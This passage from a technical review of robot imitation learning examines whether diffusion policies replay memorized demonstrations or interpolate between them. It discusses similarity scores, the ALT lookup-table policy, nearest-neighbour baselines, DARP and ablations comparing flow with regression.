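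The near-perfect scores at the 30 trained positions are not evidence for replay over interpolation, since any policy that accurately reproduces its training data would get them. Scores near a trained position are almost as uninformative. On a grid with 10 cm spacing, a perfect interpolator would score 0.9 when the cup is one centimetre from a trained position. When He and colleagues move the cup slowly away from a trained position, scores should therefore be high at first whether the policy replays or interpolates.

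At the centre of four trained positions, by contrast, a policy that replays demonstrations would score 1 and one that interpolates would score 0.29. There, He and colleagues report that the policy's output closely matched one of the four neighbours, whereas a perfect interpolator's output would be equally far from all of them. This result is much better evidence for replay than the scores at trained positions.

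The generality of the result is harder to judge because He et al. describe the outputs between trained positions in words and plots, without an average score, and don't state the distance between cups in centimetres. The demonstrations may have been so far apart that even a policy that can interpolate over short distances copied them instead.

A policy that blends demonstrations can also have a high average score. With demonstrations 10 cm apart and one unit of latent distance per centimetre, a policy using Pari and colleagues' formula scores 0.88 when the cup is 4 cm from one demonstration. Its average along the whole line is 0.93, although it never outputs an exact copy between the two demonstrations. The score falls sharply only near the midpoint, where it reaches 0.5. A policy with a high average may therefore still be blending, with most of the weight on one neighbour, even though the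 average can rule out accurate interpolation along the line.

With even sharper weights, the blended output matches one neighbour at nearly every position, including most positions near the centre. The difference between blending and replay then matters little in practice.

### What a low score can mean

Even if a score near 1 away from the demonstrations suggests copying, a low score does not by itself show interpolation, because the score measures only the output's distance from the closest demonstration, not its direction. An output scores 0.5 if it lies halfway between two demonstrations, or if the policy copies one of them with an error of half the spacing between them in an unrelated direction, such as straight up.

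Scoring the output against the second-closest demonstration helps to tell these cases apart. Applying the same formula to A₂ gives

S₂ = 1 − d(output, A₂) / d(A₁, A₂)

The halfway output scores 0.5 against both demonstrations. The output that strayed at a right angle scores 0.5 against the first and about −0.12 against the second. The two scores add up to at most 1, and they reach 1 only if every point of the output lies on the straight line between the matching points of the two demonstrations. He and colleagues can make this kind of comparison because they plot scores for other training sequences as well as the closest one.

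On a grid, a blend of four neighbours needn't lie between any two of them. At the centre of a cell, the scores against the two closest demonstrations each round to 0.29 and their sum to only 0.59, even though the interpolation is perfect. Testing for interpolation would require finding the weighted average of all four demonstrations that comes closest to the output, then measuring the distance between them. A small distance would point to interpolation and a large one to error. Even if the distance were small, the policy might have blended the demonstrations with the wrong weights and missed the cup.

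The score can also fall below zero for a policy that works perfectly. Demonstrations along the edge of the empty square are a normal distance apart, but the middle of a large square may be further than that from every demonstration. If the nearest two demonstrations are 10 cm apart and the correct path lies 12 cm from the closer one, the correct path scores −0.2. The same can happen when a policy correctly reaches well beyond the grid.

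Inconsistency in human demonstrations also lowers scores. Suppose someone demonstrates the same grasp twice, and the two recordings differ only in how the hand wobbled. If the wobbles are independent, the recordings are about 1.4 times as far from each other as each is from the smooth motion underneath. A policy that learned that smooth motion would score only 0.29 at a position it had trained on, even though it moves more smoothly than the person did.

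The interpolation scores in the table are based on the assumption that the policy reproduces each recorded motion at its trained position, including the wobble of the demonstrator's hand. This assumption matters little for the cup experiment if neighbouring grasps differed by much more than that wobble. If many demonstrations in a dataset overlapped, a high score would be stronger evidence of memorization, because a policy that averaged out human quirks couldn't score highly.

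### A cat, a dog and a default grasp

In the distractor tests, the policy produced an ordinary grasping motion that closely matched a demonstration, even when a picture of a cat replaced the fixed camera's view. Across the distractor conditions, the score for the closest demonstration stayed near 1 and the score for the second closest fell towards 0.

However, the cup stayed at a trained position throughout these tests, so the motion demonstrated there was the correct one. A policy that ignored the distractor and computed the grasp would also have scored close to 1. Ignoring the distractor may not have been very hard, because He and colleagues replaced only the fixed camera's image with the cat or dog, and the wrist camera presumably still showed the real scene.

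Across the seven distractor conditions that He and colleagues tested, the diffusion policy matched the correct demonstration in five. In the other two, which they describe as more severe shifts, it matched a wrong one. The five correct matches show only that the policy tolerates changes to the image, which is compatible with both replay and computation.

The two wrong matches are better evidence for replay. In both, the policy closely copied a demonstration for the wrong place, as a lookup table does when it matches the wrong key. If a distractor had instead corrupted a network's estimate of the cup's position, we would expect the robot to reach for the corrupted position, and there's no obvious reason for that to coincide with one of the 30 demonstrated positions. An estimate that fell at random within the grid would give an average score of about 0.62.

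He et al. also found that most of the high scores under distractors belonged to a single training trajectory. When the images were unfamiliar, the policy seemed to revert to one or two fallback sequences, a default behaviour they call surprising.

The policy's preference for one or two demonstrations when given an unfamiliar image is also surprising in light of the closed-form denoiser. If the image gave the policy no information about which demonstration to use, all 30 would be about equally likely, and the starting noise would select different ones on different runs. The preference suggests that the network extracts something from the image that is closer to a few training observations than to the rest. A lookup table with a learned key could easily behave this way, because its encoder maps every image, even a picture of a cat, to a point in the latent space, and one of the stored observations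 will be nearest to that point.

Alternatively, the network may compute actions but produce outputs that level off at the edge of the range it learned, so that very strange inputs could all lead to the same extreme motion. This explanation would be hard to exclude if the default grasps were for cups at the corners of the grid, but much less plausible if they were for cups in the interior. He and colleagues don't discuss where the default grasps lie.

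The policy's motion gives little warning that something is wrong. If a robot is shown a picture of a cat and reaches smoothly for an empty spot, its action chunk alone looks the same as that of a robot reaching for a cup.

### Two simulated tasks

He et al. repeated their analysis on two tasks from Robomimic, a simulated benchmark for learning from demonstrations. In Can, the robot moves a can from one table to another. In Square, it places a square ring over a square peg. Each task had 196 demonstrations for training and four held out for validation.

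| Task | Average similarity score | Average deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Can | 0.88 | 2.0 mm |
| Square | 0.82 | 4.4 mm |

These numbers also roughly indicate the spacing between demonstrations. In Can, a deviation of 2.0 mm accounts for the missing 0.12, so the two closest demonstrations were typically about 17 mm apart. The same calculation gives about 24 mm for Square. Both figures are approximate because dividing one average by another isn't the same as averaging the individual ratios. Gaps this small make copying workable. On a square grid with 17 mm spacing, replaying the nearest demonstration would miss the right path by about 6 mm on average and 12 mm at worst, which a gripper may well tolerate.

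Both scores are higher than a perfect interpolator would average, which is 0.75 with demonstrations along a line and 0.62 with demonstrations over a grid. The gap is larger if the objects were placed at random, as they usually are in simulated benchmarks. A perfect interpolator would then average only about 0.1, if the positions are spread over a flat area and trajectories shift in proportion to the object's position. The average is this low because the two closest demonstrations are sometimes almost identical, and dividing by the tiny distance between them produces large negative scores.

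He and colleagues examined outputs for both training and validation observations, and they report 0.88 and 0.82 as overall averages without giving the proportion of each. If the scores came only from observations the policy hadn't trained on, they would be good evidence against accurate interpolation, though not against a sharp blend. But if half the observations came from the training set and half lay along lines between demonstrations, a perfect interpolator would also average 0.88.

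If training observations made up nearly all of the average, as they would if every demonstration counted equally, the shortfalls of 0.12 and 0.18 from a perfect score of 1 would measure how imprecisely the policy reproduced its training data. They might come from ordinary error or from the network smoothing out some of the demonstrators' wobble. They would not show whether the policy copies or interpolates on observations that fall between demonstrations, because a policy that reproduced its training data perfectly would score 1 on the training observations either way.

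The validation demonstrations allow a more direct test, because they show what a person did in a situation the policy never trained on. If the policy replays training demonstrations, its output for that situation should lie closer to one of them than to the person's motion, while a policy that computes the action well should show the opposite pattern. He et al. plotted the outputs against the training demonstrations, the validation demonstrations and both combined, but their written summary doesn't separate these comparisons. With only four validation demonstrations per task, even a clear result would be tentative.

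One could also score the four validation demonstrations against the training set. The people who recorded them weren't copying from a table, so their scores would show how close an independent motion comes to an existing demonstration by chance. A policy score of 0.88 would be strong evidence of memorization if people scored 0.3 in the same situations, but very weak evidence if they scored 0.85.

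It is also somewhat unclear what the simulated scores compare. He and colleagues call the outputs rollouts, which usually means the whole paths a robot follows while running a policy. A whole path may join chunks from several demonstrations, which would lower its score against any single demonstration even if each chunk were an exact copy. If so, the scores of 0.88 and 0.82 understate how closely the policy copied.

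### When the copying begins

All these measurements come from fully trained policies. He et al. examined the robot policy at an earlier stage of training in only one experiment, their early-stopping test. The policy with the lowest validation loss couldn't yet reproduce its training actions. The test measured error on training observations, where replay and accurate interpolation would produce the same output, so it can't show which of the two the policy later learns.

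The rise in validation loss is a little more informative. He and colleagues don't name the dataset they used for this test, but if it came from the cup experiment, where each position had one demonstration, then holding out a third of the demonstrations meant holding out a third of the positions. A policy learning an accurate rule for reaching the cup should have improved at those positions too, while one learning to replay would have become increasingly confident in the motion demonstrated for a nearby position, raising the loss. But the loss would also rise if the policy interpolated well and memorized only the wobble in its training data.

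A more useful experiment would compute similarity scores throughout training for cup positions that lie between the trained ones. Image models learn to produce good new outputs before they start copying. If robot policies do the same, the output for a cup at the centre of four trained positions would start out imprecise, settle somewhere between the actions demonstrated at those positions, and then move towards one of them as training continued. If the output went straight from noise to a copy, the policy would never have learned to interpolate, and stopping training early would not produce interpolation.

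### ACT and GR00T on the same data

The 2025 experiments tested only diffusion policies, so they couldn't show whether copying came from the method or would happen with any policy trained on so little data. *Demystifying Robot Diffusion Policies* addresses this by training a diffusion policy and two other kinds of policy, ACT and GR00T, on the same dataset. The diffusion policy memorized the demonstrated actions and handled unfamiliar images surprisingly well. ACT interpolated between demonstrated actions but handled unfamiliar images poorly. GR00T, which had been pretrained extensively on other data, interpolated and also handled unfamiliar images well.

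The result for ACT weakens He and colleagues' argument that the demonstrations are too sparse for a network to learn to interpolate. If ACT interpolated after training on the same demonstrations, something about the diffusion policy, or about how people train it, must also contribute to the copying.

Comparing ACT with a standard diffusion policy can't isolate what determines whether a policy interpolates. ACT uses no random noise when the robot runs, so the same observation always produces the same prediction. Such a network tends to give intermediate outputs for intermediate inputs unless it has learned a sharp boundary between them. But the two policies also differ in architecture and training loss, and any of these differences could affect interpolation. Separating their effects would require changing them one at a time.

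In their conference slides, He and colleagues say that ACT shows action generalization in both familiar and unfamiliar situations, and that it is brittle in the unfamiliar ones. When the cup is in a new position, an output between two demonstrations may well be correct. But if the cup is in a trained position and only the background changes, the correct output is the demonstrated motion, and any departure from it is an error. A low similarity score then shows that the distractor disturbed the policy, and calling it generalization would be misleading. Evidence that ACT interpolates should therefore come from tests that move the cup.

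The same point helps reconcile two descriptions of GR00T. The conference abstract describes it as interpolating and robust, while the slides describe a mix of interpolation and memorization under unfamiliar conditions. A policy that interpolates when the cup moves and returns the demonstrated motion when only the background changes would fit both descriptions. Both responses would be correct, even though the second looks like memorization by the similarity score.

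GR00T is in one respect the more informative comparison with the diffusion policy, because its action expert also produces actions by removing noise. If it interpolates after training on the same demonstrations, a policy can generate actions from noise without copying. He and colleagues attribute GR00T's behaviour to its pretraining. That is plausible, because a network that has already learned from many other tasks how movements vary with an object's position has less to learn from a few dozen demonstrations. *GR00T N1* (2025), which describes the first version of the model, also compared the model with a diffusion policy to show the benefits of pretraining when data for the new task are limited, but it compared success rates and not how closely the outputs copied demonstrations. Isolating the effect of pretraining on copying would require training GR00T's architecture from scratch on the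 same demonstrations and measuring its outputs for cups between the trained positions.

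## Replacing the network with an explicit lookup table

If a diffusion policy works as a lookup table, an actual lookup table should be able to replace it. He et al. tested this with the Action Lookup Table (ALT), a policy that searches the demonstrations for the observation most like the current one and replays the actions recorded there. ALT has no denoising steps and no network that generates actions. If it completes a task as often as a diffusion policy does, retrieval is sufficient for that task.

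That doesn't show that the diffusion policy retrieves. A person who can multiply gives the same answer to 7 × 8 as a printed multiplication table, so we can't tell from the answer how the person got it. We can learn more when the table fails. If a diffusion policy can do a task that no lookup table could do, however the table matched observations, the policy must be doing something other than retrieval. The comparison can therefore count against the hypothesis only on tasks where replaying a recorded movement might not be good enough. Even there, one table's failure isn't decisive, because another table with a better key might have succeeded.

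### How ALT finds a match

ALT's values are just the recorded movements, so nearly all the design work goes into the key. Each recorded time step contains an image from the wrist camera, an image from the fixed camera and the gripper's pose. An 18-layer image network, pretrained on a large collection of ordinary photographs, compresses each image into a vector. Another network combines these vectors with an encoding of the pose into a single vector z, scaled to length one.

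He and colleagues train this encoder by contrastive learning, which teaches a network which inputs belong together. The program makes two altered versions of every recorded frame and encodes both. It then adjusts the encoder so that two versions of the same frame get similar vectors, while versions of different frames get dissimilar ones. For a version with vector z, whose partner has vector z′, the loss is

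L = −log [ exp(sim(z, z′) / T) / Σₖ exp(sim(z, zₖ) / T) ]

Here sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The sum covers all the other versions in the training batch, including the partner. The temperature T controls how much differences in similarity count. At the paper's value of 0.4, a partner with similarity 1 contributes about 12 times as much to the sum as an unrelated frame with similarity 0.

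This loss doesn't include actions. The encoder learns to ignore whatever the alterations change and to register any other difference between frames, whether or not it matters for grasping a cup. The loss treats two frames recorded a moment apart as different, just as it does two frames with the cup at opposite ends of the table. A diffusion policy's image encoder instead learns from errors in denoising actions. So even if a diffusion policy does retrieve stored chunks, it probably matches observations using a different key than ALT does.

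After training, ALT encodes every frame of every demonstration as a vector and stores it in a memory bank with the demonstration's number and the frame's position in that demonstration. At run time, ALT encodes the current observation and finds the stored vector with the highest cosine similarity. If that similarity is below a chosen threshold, ALT classes the observation as out of distribution and the robot performs a safe fallback behaviour. Otherwise, the robot follows the matched demonstration from the matched frame.

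### ALT on the cup task

On the cup-grasping task, He and colleagues compared ALT with the diffusion policy and with a nearest-neighbour search on raw pixels.

| | Pixel search | Diffusion policy | ALT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct demonstration identified | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Task completed by the real robot | 63.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Time per inference | 0.09 s | 2.65 s | 0.009 s |
| Model size | not applicable | 5.3 GB | 45.5 MB |

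The version of ALT that completed every grasp used a threshold of 0.75 and apparently left the gripper's pose out of the key.

The pixel search replays the same recorded movements as ALT, so the gap of almost 37 percentage points must come from how the two policies match observations. A likely cause is that one grasp requires many lookups. If a grasp took 20 lookups and any bad match ruined it, a search that was right 97.7% of the time would complete only 63% of grasps. Pixel distance is also a poor guide to relevance because the robot's arm fills far more of the picture than the cup does, so the nearest stored frame may match the arm's position but not the cup's. Slow computation can't explain the gap, since the pixel search was about 30 times faster than the diffusion policy.

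ALT's perfect score is limited evidence for the lookup hypothesis because these trials placed the cup at trained positions, where the recorded movement is also the correct one. ALT only had to match the scene to one of 30 demonstrations and follow it, so replay had little chance to fail. A more informative trial would put the cup halfway between trained positions and count how often each policy picks it up. If ALT succeeded about as often as the diffusion policy there, replay would be sufficient for new cup positions too. Also, if the score comes from one attempt at each of the 30 positions, ALT's true success rate could still be as low as about 90%.

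The seven distractor tests also kept the cup at a trained position. ALT matched the correct demonstration in five, the same number as the diffusion policy, and rejected the other two as out of distribution. The pixel search was right in six, even though it failed more than a third of its grasps. A hammer on a bare patch of table adds nearly the same amount to the pixel distance from every stored image, so the order of the matches barely changes. Finding the right match despite a hammer is therefore a fairly easy test of a lookup key, and a poor predictor of whether the robot will complete a grasp.

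ALT's ability to reject an observation is useful because the diffusion policy gives no such warning. But when He and colleagues raised the rejection threshold from 0.75 to 0.9, ALT rejected all seven conditions, including the five in which it had found the right demonstration. A robot with that setting would stop whenever someone left a tool on the table. The researchers say that ALT needed careful tuning of this threshold, the temperature and the length of training.

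ALT saves time and memory, but how much depends on the set-up. Mishra and Manchester ran 100 denoising steps in 0.078 seconds on a graphics card, using a diffusion policy with about 4 million parameters that took in positions instead of images. ALT would be much less than 300 times faster than a policy like that. ALT's 45.5 MB of memory is about the size of the 18-layer image network alone, so it seems to leave out most of the stored demonstrations. The diffusion policy's 5.3 GB is more than four times the memory needed for the parameters of the largest network Chi and colleagues describe, and may include data needed only for training.

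A lookup table also grows with its dataset, while a diffusion policy stays the same size. If each vector held 512 numbers, the 27,000 or so frames in the real-world Push-T demonstrations would take up about 55 MB. A hundred times as many frames would take up 5.5 GB, as much as the diffusion policy. He and colleagues acknowledge that they tested ALT only on small datasets and that it may perform worse or run more slowly on larger ones. The conference paper, *Demystifying Robot Diffusion Policies*, claims comparable performance only where data are scarce.

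These practical advantages do not depend on whether the lookup hypothesis is true. If ALT can do a job, it may be the better choice for a small robot with a slow processor, even if the diffusion policy computes its actions rather than looking them up.

### Harder tasks and a simpler key

Mishra and Manchester got a much less favourable result for retrieval when they ran a one-nearest-neighbour policy on standard simulated benchmarks. Each task had 200 demonstrations, and the policies received the positions of the robot and the objects rather than images. The nearest-neighbour policy compared the last two observations with those in the demonstrations and returned the chunk of actions stored with the closest match. They also ran their closed-form policy, which smooths between the actions of many neighbours, and took the scores of the trained diffusion policies from Chi and colleagues.

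| Task | Nearest neighbour | Closed-form policy | Diffusion policy (convolutional) | Diffusion policy (transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Square | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Transport | 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Tool Hang | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.87 |

These are fractions of attempts that succeeded. Transport requires two robot arms to work together, and Tool Hang requires the robot to handle two tools. The nearest-neighbour policy did better on simulated Push-T than on those tasks. The Push-T score is the share of the target that the block covers, and the nearest-neighbour policy scored 0.63, compared with 0.80 for the closed-form policy and 0.79 for the transformer diffusion policy. Push-T gives credit for partial coverage, but an attempt to move a can scores nothing if the can slips out of the gripper.

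The results contrast sharply with ALT's, but the two experiments differ in almost every respect. ALT used a learned key and was tested with cups exactly where a demonstrator had put them, whereas the nearest-neighbour policy used an untrained key on simulated tasks that start from varied object positions.

### Wrong match or missing action?

A lookup table can fail because none of its stored chunks would work, or because it contains a chunk that would work but returns a different one. These failures are evidence against the lookup hypothesis only if the first kind is common in situations where diffusion policies succeed.

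Mishra and Manchester attribute the main weakness of their closed-form policy to how it matches observations to demonstrations. Both their policies use a Mahalanobis distance, which rescales the observations so that they vary equally in every direction among nearby demonstrations. This prevents a variable from dominating just because its units are small, but it also makes irrelevant variables count as much as relevant ones.

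For example, a round can needs the same grasp however it has been turned about its own axis. Suppose one demonstration differs from the current scene by 0.5 units in the can's position and 2 units in its rotation, while another differs by 1.5 units in position and 0.2 in rotation. Their distances are about 2.1 and 1.5, so the policy picks the second demonstration and reaches for the wrong place, although the first would have brought the gripper three times closer. Unlike a fixed distance, a network that learns from actions can learn that rotation doesn't matter. The problem with a fixed distance grows with the number of variables. An observation in Transport contains 36 numbers, and the policy compares two observations at a time.

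Some evidence suggests that suitable recorded actions were available in the Can task. He and colleagues found that their diffusion policy's outputs in this task were on average 2.0 mm from the closest recorded movement. If this also holds for scenes outside the training data, a table that returned that movement would send the gripper almost exactly where the policy does. The table's success rate of 0.02 would then have to come from returning the wrong recorded movement.

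The Can task also best supports the opposite explanation. The closed-form policy did unusually badly on it, and Mishra and Manchester suggest this may be because the can's starting positions cover a much larger area. The same 200 demonstrations are spread more thinly over that area, so the nearest recorded grasp is more likely to miss.

Both training-free policies use the same distance, so the gap between them needs another explanation. Drawing on many neighbours raised the score in Square from 0.14 to 0.80. One possible reason is that smoothing creates actions between the stored ones, which a strict lookup table can't do. Another is that the closed-form policy depends less on any single match. If a misleading demonstration lies closest but several good ones are nearly as close, the nearest-neighbour policy always picks the misleading one, while the closed-form policy will often pick a good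 one.

Mishra and Manchester varied the amount of action smoothing in Square. Performance stayed acceptable across several orders of magnitude and peaked just below the amount of smoothing that ruined it. With very little smoothing, the closed-form policy returns stored chunks almost unchanged, so the in-between actions seem to improve its performance in Square without being essential. This suggests that matching is the larger problem, at least for that task.

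A direct test would use the diffusion policy, instead of the distance measure, to choose the stored chunk. At each step, the policy would generate an output, and the robot would execute the stored chunk closest to it. If the robot still succeeded, the demonstrations would contain all the actions the task needs, and the nearest-neighbour policy's failures would come from choosing the wrong chunks. If the success rate fell sharply, the task would depend on the small differences between the diffusion policy's outputs and the recorded chunks. Square would suit this test because the robot has to fit a ring over a peg and the average difference there was 4.4 mm.

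### Failures that both kinds of policy share

The closed-form policy most often fails by entering a loop. This happens in regions with few demonstrations, where the robot finishes a chunk in a situation much like the one it started from and receives a similar chunk again. Mishra and Manchester saw trained diffusion policies do the same, though less often. In Push-T, both kinds of policy looped when the block was in the top left quarter of the screen. Longer chunks helped the closed-form policy because the robot ended each one further from where it had begun.

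They also note that the same tasks tend to be hard for both the closed-form policy and trained diffusion policies. The closed-form policy and the convolutional diffusion policy both struggle with Tool Hang, while some other neural policies fail completely on tasks that these two can do. One of those, Implicit Behavioural Cloning, scored zero on all four tasks in the table. The researchers propose the closed-form policy as a quick stand-in for studying trained ones, since it takes half a second to prepare, while their diffusion policy takes over four hours to train.

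This is rather weak evidence of a shared mechanism. The transformer diffusion policy reached 0.87 on Tool Hang, so the lookup table resembles one design much more than the other, and the Can task doesn't fit the pattern for either. The shared loop in Push-T is more specific evidence, because it occurs in the same part of the screen. But sparse data would make many kinds of policy unreliable there, and a policy that computes its actions can also get stuck in a loop.

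The closed-form policy also failed in a way one would expect of replay. Mishra and Manchester gave it only simulated Push-T demonstrations and ran it on a real robot, where it returned the block to its target in 72% of 25 attempts. The simulation has walls around the edge, but the real table had none, and in some failed attempts the policy made pushes that rely on a wall to hold the block. A policy trained on the same demonstrations might well make the same mistake, since none of them show what happens without a wall.

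### Older retrieval policies and learned corrections

Robots that act by looking up examples are much older than diffusion policies. In 1994, Salzberg and Aha applied nearest-neighbour methods to catching a ball. The best-known visual version is VINN (Visual Imitation through Nearest Neighbours), a door-opening policy that Pari and colleagues built in 2021. ALT's new contribution is therefore more the comparison with a diffusion policy than retrieval itself.

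More recent work combines retrieval with a trained network. Pfeifer, Pronovost and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning*, describe a policy called DARP that retrieves neighbours and learns how to correct for the differences between them and the current situation. For each neighbour, a network receives the neighbour's state sᵢ, its recorded action aᵢ and the difference sᵢ − s, where s is the current state. It proposes an action, and DARP averages the proposals:

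â = (1/k) Σ f(sᵢ, aᵢ, sᵢ − s)

If the demonstrator follows the linear rule a = −Ks, copying the action from the neighbouring state sᵢ gives −Ksᵢ, which is wrong by K times the difference between the states. The network can generalize in the value by adding the correction K(sᵢ − s) to the stored action, which gives −Ks, the correct action for the current state s.

Pfeifer and colleagues compared DARP with plain retrieval on four simulated walking and running tasks. The scores are rewards for moving forward, so higher is better.

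| Policy | Hopper | Ant | Walker | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the nearest neighbour's action | 712 | −306 | 419 | −179 |
| Weighted average of neighbours, as in VINN | 1,704 | 847 | 1,485 | 1,946 |
| Ordinary trained network | 2,314 | 2,376 | 2,658 | 1,063 |
| DARP | 3,546 | 4,383 | 4,894 | 5,515 |

Copying came last in every task, and averaging the neighbours' actions did much better. DARP did far better than averaging, so the network's corrections must add something that a blend of stored actions doesn't provide. However, running is a hard test of replay because a legged robot has to adjust its balance continuously. An arm reaching for a cup can often be a few millimetres off and still succeed.

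In ablations on a simulated block-stacking task, DARP's gains depended crucially on the difference vectors, while removing the neighbours' recorded actions had only a modest effect. This makes sense because the network can subtract the difference from the neighbour's state to recover the current state, then compute an action without a stored one. DARP also did badly with only a few neighbours and best with about 500. A policy that averages 500 corrected proposals and can largely do without the recorded actions is hardly a lookup table. The neighbours act more like reference points for measuring the current situation.

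Retrieval still matters in DARP, since choosing neighbours at random badly hurt its performance. Pfeifer and colleagues think retrieval helps the network cope with slightly unfamiliar states. They looked at six pairs of runs in which the ordinary network failed and DARP succeeded. When the runs in each pair diverged, the state was rarer than 99% of training states, but the difference between it and its neighbours was of a kind familiar from training.

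Most of these comparisons involve networks that predict an action directly. But in a test where a real robot had to screw a leg into a small table, both policies generated their actions by diffusion, and DARP succeeded in 92% of 50 attempts, compared with 44% for the ordinary diffusion policy. The ordinary policy may have been replaying recorded movements and needed a correction for the exact position of the leg, or it may have been computing its actions imprecisely, which the same correction would also help. The result suggests that the ordinary policy failed to learn something useful from its demonstrations, because DARP was trained on the same ones.

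### Starting from a retrieved chunk

A different hybrid can be adjusted gradually from a diffusion policy to a lookup table. In *Retrieve-Augmented Generation for Speeding up Diffusion Policy without Additional Training*, Odonchimed, Matsushima and colleagues (2025) retrieve the chunk stored with the nearest training observation, add noise to it and use an already trained diffusion policy to denoise it. Because the process starts from a plausible movement, it can skip some of the denoising steps. The method is an ordinary diffusion policy if it skips no steps, and the robot executes the retrieved chunk unchanged if it skips them all.

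They tried this with two types of diffusion model on four datasets (Push-T, Tool Hang and two versions of Square). The table gives success as a percentage of the same model's success with all its steps. The columns without retrieval use a fast sampler that starts from pure noise.

| Denoising steps used | Model 1, no retrieval | Model 1, retrieval | Model 2, no retrieval | Model 2, retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
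| One in 4 | 100% | 73% | 96% | 103% |
| One in 10 | 61% | 69% | 92% | 96% |
| One in 20 | 16% | 64% | 80% | 82% |

Starting from a retrieved chunk helped Model 1 greatly when only five of the 100 steps remained, so the chunk must have been roughly the right movement much of the time. With 25 steps, however, the model performed considerably worse when it started from the retrieved chunk than when it started from pure noise, which preserved all of its performance.

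That loss is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the lookup hypothesis. If the policy had been about to output the retrieved chunk anyway, starting close to it should not have hurt performance. Either the policy would often have produced a different chunk that worked better, or restarting the sampler partway through itself hurt performance. For Model 2, Odonchimed and colleagues used a method that always adds the maximum amount of noise. This presumably hides most of the retrieved chunk, which would explain why retrieval changed the results by only 2 to 7 percentage points.

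The policy might also retrieve demonstrated actions but measure similarity differently from the search. All of these experiments used object positions, and the search measured the distance between them after putting each variable on a common scale. A trained network could rank the same demonstrations quite differently. For policies that use cameras, Odonchimed and colleagues propose searching with the diffusion policy's own image encoder. That would be a fairer test of the lookup hypothesis, because He and colleagues claim that the policy does its matching in its own latent space. If starting from chunks retrieved in that space still lowered the success rate, the similarity measure would be a less likely explanation.

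## Removing parts of the generative policy

Unlike ordinary regression, a diffusion or flow policy can give different outputs for the same observation, trains on noisy actions, and refines its output in steps. Pan and colleagues removed these features separately, on 28 simulated benchmarks, to find out which ones a robot needs. They mostly measured success and didn't check whether outputs for new observations repeat individual recorded chunks, so their experiments don't test replay directly. But several results limit what kind of lookup table a policy could be, especially how randomly it could choose its entries.

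### Flow and regression on the same networks

Earlier studies often compared a diffusion policy built on a modern network with a regression policy built on an older one. Pan and colleagues gave both methods the same networks. To turn a flow policy into a regression policy, they set its noise input and step number to zero and trained it to predict the recorded action chunk in one pass. They tried a convolutional network and two transformers, each with about 20 million parameters, and fine-tuned π0 on LIBERO, a set of 130 tasks with written instructions.

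Flow beat regression by more than 5% on only a few tasks, mainly those that require high precision. Whether the policy received images or object positions made no consistent difference. The table gives each method's best success rate with object positions as input. It includes a two-step policy described below.

| Task | Regression | Flow | Two-step policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
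| Square | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Push-T | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Kitchen | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Transport | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Tool Hang | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

These scores come from the best checkpoint of the best network, which somewhat favors regression. Averaged over the last five checkpoints, the best scores on Push-T were 0.95 for flow and 0.89 for regression. The choice of network often affected scores as much as the choice of method. On Tool Hang, for example, regression scored 0.40 with one transformer and 0.68 with the convolutional network.

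Given the closed-form denoiser, we would expect regression and flow policies to perform almost equally well at the training observations. Each training observation normally has one recorded action chunk, and both methods minimize their loss by returning it, so a regression policy can memorize its demonstrations as completely as a flow policy can. Near parity is therefore consistent with the lookup hypothesis. It also suggests that most of these tasks don't require generating actions from noise, whether or not the policy memorizes.

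Similarity scores for these matched pairs of policies would be very useful, because the diffusion policy and ACT that He and colleagues compared differ in both network and training method. If a flow policy copied demonstrated actions at new cup positions while a regression policy with the same network interpolated between them, the training method would be responsible for the difference.

### A two-step policy that matches flow

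Pan and colleagues divide a flow policy into three components. The first is fitting a distribution, or learning the whole range of actions a demonstrator might take instead of predicting a single action. The second is adding noise to the network's input during training. The third is supervised repeated steps, in which the network takes its own output as input and the training loss covers each step.

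Their two-step policy keeps the last two components and drops the first. If π is the network, o the observation, a the recorded chunk and z random noise, the training loss is

‖π(o, 0, 0) − a‖² + ‖π(o, 0.9a + 0.1z, 0.9) − a‖²

The last number in each bracket tells the network which step it is performing. The first term trains it to predict the chunk from the observation alone, as in regression. The second trains it to recover the chunk from a slightly shrunken and noisy copy. When the robot runs, the policy makes a first guess â₀ and then improves it:

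â₀ = π(o, 0, 0), then â = π(o, 0.9â₀, 0.9)

There is no random noise at this stage, so the same observation always produces the same chunk.

The noise in training matters because the first guess is never perfect. Suppose the correct action is 1 and the first guess is 0.95. The second step then receives 0.9 times that, or 0.855. In training, its inputs for this action were centred on 0.9 with a typical spread of 0.1, so it has trained on inputs like 0.855. Without the noise, it would have trained only on exactly 0.9 times the recorded action, and could have reached zero loss by dividing its input by 0.9. It would then have turned 0.855 back into 0.95, leaving the first guess's error uncorrected.

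The ablations on Tool Hang fit this explanation. Averaged over the three networks, the two-step policy succeeded in 80% of attempts. A one-step policy with noise and a two-step policy without noise each succeeded in 54%. Removing the loss on the first step of the two-step policy lowered success to 42%. In a separate test with the convolutional network, the two-step policy succeeded 50% of the time using only its first guess and 74% using its second.

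He et al. attribute a diffusion policy's varied behaviour to slight randomness in which training sequence it recalls. The two-step policy has no such randomness and still performs about as well as flow. If these policies succeed by acting as lookup tables, the lookup must therefore work without randomness.

The ablations don't show how the second step changes the first guess. It could move the guess to the nearest recorded chunk, which would be a form of lookup, or towards a plausible chunk that nobody recorded. To test this, one could place an object between demonstrated positions and measure how far each guess is from the nearest recorded chunk. If the second step is doing lookup, the second guess should match a recorded chunk almost exactly.

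Repeated steps may not be the only way to get this improvement. In *Residual Modeling Closes the Regression and Generative Policy Gap in Robot Learning* (2026), a single-pass regression policy averages 91.3% over ten tasks, compared with 91.5% for the two-step policy. The paper takes the two-step policy's scores from Pan and colleagues' published results instead of rerunning the policy, so small differences in set-up could affect the comparison.

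### One action or several?

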